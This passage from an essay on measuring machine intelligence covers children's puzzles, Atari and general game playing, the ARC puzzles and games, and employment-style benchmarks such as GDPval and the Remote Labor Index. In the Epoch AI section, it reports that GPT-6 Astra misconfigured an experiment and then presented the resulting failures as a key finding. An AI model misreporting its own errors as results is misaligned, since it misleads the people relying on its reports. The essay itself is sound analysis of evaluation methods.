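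Chen and colleagues think that models fail because they lose detail when they turn shapes into words. They tested this by having image generators draw answers to 280 adapted puzzles. The best generator solved 18.3% of the puzzles but none of the mazes. Its score isn't directly comparable with the language models' scores, but it doesn't suggest that avoiding words is enough to solve the puzzles.

Scores then rose quickly. *Kimi K3*, a model card published later in 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, reports 85.7% on BabyVision for its own model and between 81.2% and 90.5% for four rivals. These models could write and run Python programs, which the models in January apparently could not. Such programs can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or trace a line. The new scores show that a model with tools can solve most of the puzzles, but not that it sees as a child does.

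Results from other 2026 tests are mixed. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, ties with the human score. But in Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*, a strong model correctly answered all 14 questions about what objects were and only 3 of 10 that required counting them. Ten questions are too few for a reliable percentage, but such a gap between naming and counting would be odd in a six-year-old.

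### The case for the developmental view

Defenders of the developmental view can argue that they expected trouble in these areas. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to give machines adult reasoning than the perception and movement of a one-year-old, and Li and colleagues connect their results with his observation. *The Tong Test* calls for testing machines in changing physical and social settings, such as a household where a robot comes across a crying baby, or a banknote beside spilled coffee. A person can tell which of these matters more without being told, but anyone who writes a question about the baby has already pointed it out.

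Infants can also be compared with machines on tests that require no language. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, described in Gothamist's *Human babies still show more common sense than AI artificial intelligence*, 84 infants and three neural networks watched the same animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. Infants look longer at events that surprise them, so researchers can infer what they expect from how long they look. After seeing a shape repeatedly approach one object, the infants tended to expect it to pursue that object again, while the networks were poor at predicting such goals. Those networks were small and specialised, so the result provides little evidence about current models.

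Some evidence also supports childhood as a way of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVLM-V2*, trained a compact model from scratch on recordings of what infants see and hear. It beat GPT-4o on some of ten tasks adapted from a set of measures for young children. This suggests that a child's experience is an efficient source of certain early skills, but it does not show that a model trained this way would go on to acquire an adult's abilities, as Turing hoped.

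The developmental researchers were right that early skills matter and are difficult for machines, but wrong if they thought a machine had to acquire them first. GPT-4 could answer university-level questions although it understood pictures poorly, and later models improved at children's puzzles without training that resembled a childhood. Gaps in early skills limit what these models can be trusted to do in a kitchen or a nursery, but they did not prevent progress in mathematics or programming.

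The preschool's best idea may have been to measure learning during the test. Language models do most of their learning before testing, and the studies of children's tasks described above mostly measure what a model can already do. The blocks task would reveal more about learning if a teacher taught a model an unfamiliar structure on Monday and asked the model to build it again on Friday. An agent that saves notes could reread them to pass, but it would still need to write down the right things on Monday.

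## Learning unfamiliar games

Learning during a test is easier to measure with a game than with a preschool. A game has a goal, gives feedback and usually has a score, and a tester can always choose one that the machine has never played. Between 2005 and 2012, researchers proposed three ways of using games to measure learning, which differ mainly in how much the machine knows about a new game at the start.

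### Rules, screens and scores

The International General Game Playing Competition began in 2005. According to Genesereth and Björnsson's *The International General Game Playing Competition* (2013), the competition's goal is to develop programs that can learn to play many games skilfully when given only the rules. AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2010) said entrants would face "previously unseen games".

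At the start of a match, each program receives the rules as statements in logic. For noughts and crosses, one statement is that players may mark a cell if it is blank and it is their turn. The program has a fixed time to study the rules and then a fixed time for each move. Deep Blue's programmers had done much of its analysis of chess in advance, and the organisers wanted to test the program rather than its programmers. Programs competed only against one another, so the results did not show how well they played compared with humans.

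In the 2012 roadmap's video-game scenario, Adams and colleagues proposed giving the machine only the picture, the sound, a controller and the score, without the rules, so it would have to work out the point of the game by experiment. The games would range from Pong, or something even simpler, to three-dimensional games such as *Half-Life*, and would include some "unknown to the AGI developers before the competition". They wanted to record both how well the machine played and how long it took to learn.

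*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned a similar idea into software that anyone could download. One of its designers was Joel Veness, who had built the AIQ test with Legg a year earlier. The software connects learning programs to games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. A program normally takes the screen image as input, chooses among 18 joystick actions and receives changes in the score as rewards. Bellemare and colleagues doubted that tests based on sums over computable environments were yet as practical as games designed for people. The games also came from independent companies, which had no reason to favour any researcher's method.

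Their first results show how much knowing a game's rules helps. A search program that could run the game ahead to see the consequences of its actions scored 290,700 on *Asterix*. The best learning program scored 987, and a person who had never played Atari games averaged 620.

Bellemare and colleagues tuned their programs on five games and tested them on 50 others. One program, which tried to recognise objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five and much worse on the rest, so results from the five alone would have overstated its ability. The researchers held back the 50 games only during tuning. Before the evaluation, the learning programs practised each test game for 5,000 rounds of up to five minutes, or as much as 17 days of play.

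### From deep Q-networks to Agent57

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind replaced the table in Q-learning with a deep neural network that reads the screen. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2015 version of this deep Q-network as the first algorithm to play a large number of Atari games at a human level. The games became a standard benchmark, but *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that evaluation methods had become very diverse, which makes published scores hard to compare.

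Researchers usually compared programs with people by using the human-normalised score:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The three quantities are the points that the agent, random play and a human tester earn in the same game. Random play gives 0% and the tester's result gives 100%. In *Skiing*, random play earns −17,098 points, the tester earned −4,337, and the best possible result is −3,272. A perfect run therefore gives

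(−3,272 + 17,098) / (−4,337 + 17,098) = 1.08

or 108%. In other games the scale has hardly any upper limit. DeepMind's MuZero reached 27,469% in *Beam Rider*, and averaged 5,662% over 57 games although it played *Venture* no better than at random. Counting the games in which a program beats the tester avoids this problem, but the tester is still a doubtful standard. Bellemare and colleagues had warned that people often don't try to maximise their score and that they bring knowledge from outside the game.

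DeepMind's Agent57 was the first program to beat the human baseline in all 57 games. It used the same algorithm and settings for every game but trained on each one separately. The table gives its training time in hours of play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames per second.

| Training on one game | Frames | Equivalent play |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the 2012 experiments | 90 million | 17 days |
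| Agent57, enough to pass the baseline in 51 games | 5 billion | 2.6 years |
| Agent57, enough to pass it in *Skiing* | 78 billion | 41 years |

Agent57 needed 41 years of play to become good at *Skiing*, which would be slow for a person. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later agent that did about as well at *Asterix* after 39 days of play as Agent57 had after 48 years. That is a larger reduction than the factor of 200 in the paper's title, which would have left about 87 days.

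Agent57 played many games well with one general method, which is what the benchmark's scores measured. It did not show that a machine could handle games unknown to its developers. Badia and colleagues knew all 57 games, had studied why earlier programs failed at *Skiing* and *Solaris*, and used ten of the hardest games to check each improvement. By then, the 2012 practice of tuning on a few games and testing once on the rest had lost its purpose, because everybody in the field knew the test games.

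### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can give a system any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He imagined a program that stores game situations with a good action for each, and looks up the nearest match. With enough stored examples, it could play any video game well, but it would be useless at anything else.

Chollet's main example was OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the team game *Dota 2* and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. He also criticised the Arcade Learning Environment and similar collections because developers know the tasks in advance. He argued that adding more known tasks tests more skills but not the ability to acquire new ones.

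He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In a simplified version of his formula, each task that a system masters contributes

difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where difficulty means how far the task goes beyond what the system already knew. A system that masters a new game in an hour scores higher than one that needs a year, if they started with the same knowledge. The tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the system, or the developers might solve them in advance.

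The formula is awkward to apply to language models. If experience includes everything in a model's pretraining, the model looks very inefficient next to a person. If it includes only what happens during the test, the developer can use pretraining to raise the model's skill without any penalty. Somebody studying how minds learn should count the pretraining, but a user has less reason to, because pretraining happens once and the model may then learn thousands of new tasks quickly.

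### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's own test, ARC, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and the official scores come from puzzles that developers have not seen.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts the early results. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, partly by training further on the examples in each puzzle. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, at a cost of $2,680 for 100 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Accuracy alone was a poor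 guide to intelligence as Chollet defines it, because systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, followed in March 2025. People take about 300 seconds to solve each one, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, but by July 2026 a leading model had scored 92.5%.

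ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A model can write new puzzles in ARC's style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, millions of times. The private puzzles are then new to the model but closely resemble those it trained on. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by ARC's numbers for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

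Scores on the first set of ARC puzzles rose sharply just when reasoning models became better at many other things, so training on similar puzzles explains some but not all of the rise. But high scores on a familiar type of puzzle don't establish how general a model's ability is. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use the rule in closely related tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

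### Games without instructions

The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games and closely resembled the roadmap's scenario. Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions, not even about how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize set up a small studio to create 135 games and published only 25 of them.

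Ten members of the public tried each game. For every level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. An agent's score for a level is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap to limit the reward for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

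When ARC Prize (2026) announced the games, it said that humans score 100% and leading AI systems 0.26%. The human figure means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game, so a typical person could score lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the test was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the private games used to test commercial models. Two newer models also scored below 1%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record score of 30.2%, and less than six weeks later GPT-6 nearly completed the test. The table shows selected scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *Results*.

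| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
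| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

The strongest version of GPT-6, called Astra, also learned efficiently by the test's own measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

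Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It wrote down objects, coordinates and rules in a compact notation it made up as it played. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, such as a maze solver it later extended to handle moving guards. The organisers of General Game Playing had supplied the rules in logic, whereas Astra worked them out from the screen and wrote its own version.

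Astra's best run was still expensive, at $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The score counts only actions within the game, while Chollet's full definition also includes prior knowledge and earlier experience. Nobody has shown that Astra is as efficient as a person by that definition.

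### The software around the model

A language model plays a game through a harness, which is software that passes each screen to the model, sends its moves to the game and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

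That result made headlines because it was higher than Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison isn't fair because the public games are easier than the private ones used to test Opus 5. Chollet accepted that companies might use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize later tested Astra on the private games with both memory setups. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other setup uses OpenAI's own memory settings. The table gives the score in percent and the total cost in thousands of dollars for four amounts of reasoning before each move.

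| Reasoning | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's settings | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

Astra did far better with OpenAI's settings and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The same model could therefore look mediocre or nearly perfect depending on how its memory worked. GPT-6's score in ARC Prize's overall results matches the higher figures, and other companies' top scores may depend on similar settings.

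It seems right to count these settings as part of the system. They contain no information about the games, and people don't forget their reasoning after every move either. But when a harness contains strategies written by someone who has studied the games, some of the intelligence is the programmer's. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses with access to three of the public games. In a variant of one game, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

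For the same reason, a perfect score on the public games means little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that achieved one for $2,986, and a program that replays recorded human moves also scores 100%. Academic researchers have little choice but to use the public games, since they cannot obtain the private ones. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent that writes programs to model unknown environments, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) both use the public set. Keeping games secret protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to check or improve on the results.

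Commercial games provide some evidence from outside ARC. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only the picture on the screen, but people have published many guides to that game. The same model beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. This is closer to an unfamiliar game, though the training data could have included plenty about the first *Slay the Spire*, and one success is little evidence of how often the model would win.

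### How long a game stays unfamiliar

Newer benchmarks have lasted less time. Researchers took about eight years to beat the human baseline in every Atari game. o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC puzzles five years after they appeared, and GPT-6 almost completed ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months after its release. ARC Prize does not treat this result as proof of general intelligence, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

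The idea of testing on unfamiliar games has held up better than any of these benchmarks. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first set of puzzles and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.6% on the games. The games may be harder or demand a better memory, but so large a gap would have been hard to predict from scores on the older puzzles. Leading models that scored within a few points of one another on the puzzles were also further apart on the games.

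Such a test works best when it is new. Once developers know the format, they can train on as many similar games as they care to create, even if the test's own games stay secret. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in scores between March and September came from such practice. Adams and colleagues' plan to draw on everything from Pong to flight simulators would partly address this, because preparing for every kind of game is much harder than preparing for one kind. Nobody appears to have run the competition as they described it.

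## Paid work and household tasks

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on AI since the 1960s, proposed measuring machine intelligence the way employers and clients routinely judge paid work, by whether the result is good enough. In a game, by contrast, the designers decide what counts as winning.

### The employment test

Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by being able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technology, he measured progress towards human-level AI as a fraction:

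progress = jobs that machines can do acceptably / all jobs on the list

His example of such a list was the job classifications of America's Job Bank, a US government website for vacancies. The sample jobs in one set of Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. Taken literally, the fraction gives every occupation the same weight, although the United States employs far more cleaners than financial examiners.

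Nilsson preferred a single educable system, which would start with "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities", to a separate program for each job. This choice changes what a score means, because a single system that has learned 500 jobs from ordinary teaching can very probably learn one more, while there is no reason to expect that any of 500 programs engineers wrote for 500 jobs could do another.

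Language models are general in this sense but less educable than the systems Nilsson had in mind. One model can attempt both a financial report and a conference schedule, using knowledge it acquired mostly in pretraining. It doesn't retain a supervisor's corrections unless it keeps notes or its developer trains it further.

### Coffee in a stranger's house

According to MIRI, the coffee test goes back to a 2007 interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test in their 2012 roadmap. They called it a special case of Nilsson's test and thought it was hard enough to serve as a Turing test for machines with bodies.

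The robot starts outside an ordinary house or flat. It has to ring the bell or knock, explain itself to the householder and go in when invited. It then finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee to the householder's taste, and serves it in another room. The householder has agreed to the visit but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. If the householder says "the coffee's in that cabinet over there", the robot may have to work out where the householder is pointing.

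Adams and colleagues considered coordination the main advance such a robot would need. The robot would have to discover problems, such as a missing filter, as well as solve them, whereas researchers normally define the problem in advance. Adams and colleagues estimated that a ten-year-old could succeed in the vast majority of homes after a week of demonstrations and practice.

They also claimed that the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat". A developer could store details of every coffee maker on the market, but could not affordably program the arm movements for each one in every possible kitchen. They argued that the only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn to make coffee and do any similar chore.

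This argument depends on cost, so it weakens as training data gets cheaper. A company with robots in thousands of homes could record enough examples to train a robot to make coffee in most kitchens, and that robot might still be unable to iron clothes. Even so, unfamiliar kitchens are much harder to prepare for than a published list of questions.

The rules don't specify how many homes the robot has to visit. A robot that fails in one home out of ten still has a 35% chance of succeeding in ten homes in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds in more than 90% of homes, testers would need 29 visits without a failure.

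### Robots in unfamiliar homes

According to Foresight Institute's *AI*, a post from about 2010, no robot of the time could come close to passing the coffee test, but robots would probably be usable within a decade and skilful a decade after that. Progress since then has been roughly as slow as predicted.

In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested two-armed, wheeled robots on chores such as putting dishes in the sink and tidying a bedroom, in homes that were not in their training data. After training on data from about 100 other homes, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained in the test home itself. This is good evidence that robots can transfer simple chores to unfamiliar rooms. In November 2025 the company reported that a newer model could fold laundry in real homes and make espresso on a professional machine. However, the robot had practised on that machine, so the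 company had not shown a robot making coffee in an unfamiliar home.

Andon Labs tested coordination more directly in October 2025 with a benchmark called Butter-Bench. A language model controlled a small wheeled robot without arms and had to bring someone butter. The task included working out which package probably contained the butter and noticing that the person had moved. The best model succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for people.

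Companies have also offered home robots that still depend on people. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid that 1X staff would operate remotely for chores the robot had not learned. A modern version of the coffee test would have to ban remote operators as well as physical help.

Language models have since become better at controlling simulated robots. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports Anthropic's scores of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra on two-armed manipulation tasks in a simulator called RoboDojo. Simulators usually simplify the liquids, friction and soft materials that make real kitchens difficult, so these scores are weak evidence about performance on the coffee test. Nobody appears to have published a run of that test under the roadmap's full rules by the end of 2025.

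### Single deliverables and whole projects

Work done at a computer is easier to test. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals supplied the tasks, each requiring a deliverable such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

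The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI reports that it has 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The model gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its finished work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's.

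GPT-5.2 matched or beat a professional in about seven out of ten comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, it did so in only one project out of forty, an automation rate of 2.5%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval's deliverables are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a language model. Many of the freelance projects require several kinds of file and hours of work in graphical software. One client, for example, wants a bathroom redesign with a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures. The freelance projects are also longer. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work and an average of 28.9, whereas GDPval's tasks take about seven hours on average. Neither score estimates how much of the economy machines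 could run, because freelance work includes little nursing and office work includes little advertising animation.

Scores also depend on who judges the work. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge who saw only the picture might have accepted the project. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to open the files and inspect them as a client would, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.3%. The automated judge ranked the models largely correctly but greatly overstated how many projects they could complete.

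Scores have risen very quickly. The table shows the automation rate for selected models. Hinchcliffe reports the last three figures from Anthropic's comparison, which may have used different settings from the earlier tests.

| Model | Automation rate (%) | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | 50 |
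| Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | 51 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 99 |

Based on project counts calculated from the percentages, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the rise came from more favourable test conditions. By July 2026, the testers were giving models a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. They had also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the project reached its spending limit, which was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. These changes seem reasonable, since a freelancer also has software and can revise a draft, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

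### Time horizons

METR's time horizons put a model's ability in a unit that any employer understands. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the models on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time people need, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

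According to Newsroom America, horizons on METR's original tasks doubled every four months. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. These horizons are the task lengths at which models have a 50% chance of success, and an employer would want a higher chance. In METR's 2025 data, models reached 80% only on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.86. If that still holds, a model with a 12-hour horizon, Cotra's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, would succeed at 80% of tasks that take people 2.4 hours and 89% of tasks that take them one hour.

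Extending the curve is risky. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

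The human times are also uncertain, which makes any single horizon less well established than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 12-hour estimate anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

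A long horizon on software tasks also doesn't transfer to other work. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models couldn't transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to readers treating a graph about software tasks as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers, and the Remote Labor Index results support that objection.

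### A new employee's first attempt

Epoch AI's researchers took the employment test literally and tried to automate their own organisation. One researcher began by testing AI agents on tasks he did regularly, a trial he described in Epoch AI's newsletter, and the agents failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the expanded test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get, then had one attempt at each task without help.

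Although the leading models met 65% of the requirements, Hong and colleagues would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, which an employer might consider worse than the wrong setting.

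The November round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again no model met the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of 122 professional tasks with checkable results. The table compares scores from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with those from the tests above, and shows how much one model's result depends on what the testers count.

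| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | average score per task | 73.1 |
| Epoch AI's tasks | requirements met | 65 |
| Agents' Last Exam | tasks passed | 42.6 |
| Remote Labor Index | projects as good as a professional's | 20.8 |
| Epoch AI's tasks | tasks acceptable without changes | 0 |

The last row is closest to Nilsson's wording, but its score is biased too, in this case downward, because testers removed a task that a machine could usually do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Under Nilsson's measure, the task would have counted as a success. If testers drop every task that machines master, the score will stay low however much work machines take over.

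One attempt without feedback also gives little evidence of whether a system is educable. A new employee who sets a limit too low and is corrected probably won't repeat the mistake. Epoch AI could test for this by explaining the mistake to the model and setting a similar task a week later. None of the tests above measures how much a model improves under a human supervisor, although Nilsson made educability central to his proposal.

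### From tasks to jobs

Nilsson counted jobs, while his successors count tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and an employer who still needs a person for some of them has not automated the job. If a job consists of 20 tasks and a machine has a 90% chance of being able to do each one, independently of the others, it has only a 12% chance of being able to do the whole job. At 95% per task, the chance is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Real tasks overlap, so the effect would be weaker, but a count of jobs that machines can do would still stay low for a long time and then rise steeply. The count would give little warning of the rise, and it would be a serious mistake to read a score near zero as a lack of ability.

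Automating part of a job can increase employment in it. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent less time counting notes and more time dealing with customers. Recent employment data are mixed. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, but other research found slightly faster job growth across all ages in highly exposed industries.

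Such figures cannot be used to score the employment test, because adoption depends on more than ability. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) rated 26% of the jobs on its site as likely to change radically, but stressed that the actual effects depend on whether and how businesses use the tools. A firm may lack the software it needs, or may need a person who is legally responsible for a diagnosis or a contract. Nilsson avoided much of this problem by asking only what machines can do.

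But his wording leaves out cost. If each of Fable 5's attempts had used its full $150 budget, the testers would have spent about $950 per project that met the standard, more than the average freelancer's price of $600. At Fable 5.2's automation rate and the same budget, the figure would be about $360. Neither figure includes the time needed to check the work and reject the failures.

"Acceptably" is also open to interpretation. Fortune (2026) reports on an MIT study in which the chance of producing "superior" work never exceeded 50% at any task length. An employer who needs only adequate text would count many more successes than one who needs excellent work. The Remote Labor Index compares each result with a professional's, a stricter standard than some clients would apply.

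In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval is wrong to select jobs by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark concentrates on fields such as chip design, biology and finance, where they expect the best models to matter most. This selection is sensible for tracking the most expensive models. It is wrong for Nilsson's purpose, because he wanted the test to expose systems that can design chips but cannot do ordinary jobs.

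Any list also goes out of date. The US government closed America's Job Bank in 2007, two years after Nilsson's article. If employers hand an occupation over to machines, people no longer ordinarily do it, and it may disappear from the next list while new occupations appear. Testers could keep the 2005 list, but programmers now do much of their work by directing models, which no job description from 2005 would include. A machine could also make a job unnecessary without being able to do it because, as Davis points out, a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of copying what people did.

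### Direct meaning and a high ceiling

Despite these problems, a result on the employment test needs less interpretation than most other scores from this period. Levesque and his colleagues had to argue that working out what a pronoun refers to requires common sense, and Mahoney had to argue that compression requires knowledge. If a model completes 99 of 240 freelance projects to a professional standard, it has done that work, whether or not one considers it intelligent. Contamination is also less of a concern, because clients can always commission new work.

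Nilsson's test also has a high ceiling. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost 0% to almost 100% in under six months. Scores on the Remote Labor Index may also approach 100% before long, since the best score has risen about sixteenfold in little more than a year and would reach the maximum if it rose another two and a half times. But the index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver as files. Nilsson's examples also included a housekeeping cleaner and a roofer's helper, and a model could complete all 240 projects in the index without being able to do either job.

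## Which shared assumptions failed, and what evaluations can do about it

The eight proposals differed on what a machine should have to do, but most assumed a similar machine, one that would know fairly little at the start, learn during the test if it learned at all, and be unaware that anyone was testing it. Language models don't fit this description, and the differences affect how people should design tests now.

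### One hard test as proof of generality

Bringsjord and Schimanski claimed that passing established mental tests is sufficient for intelligence. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote the same assumption about their own test into the rules of their bet, and Levesque and colleagues considered a strong version of it for pronoun questions. The pronoun questions provide the clearest counterexample, because RoBERTa scored 90% on the Winograd schemas but could do little else.

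A harder test would not necessarily have been more reliable, because the designer of even a much harder test can wrongly assume that machines must solve it the way people do. The pronoun questions were already hard enough that no program passed in 2016.

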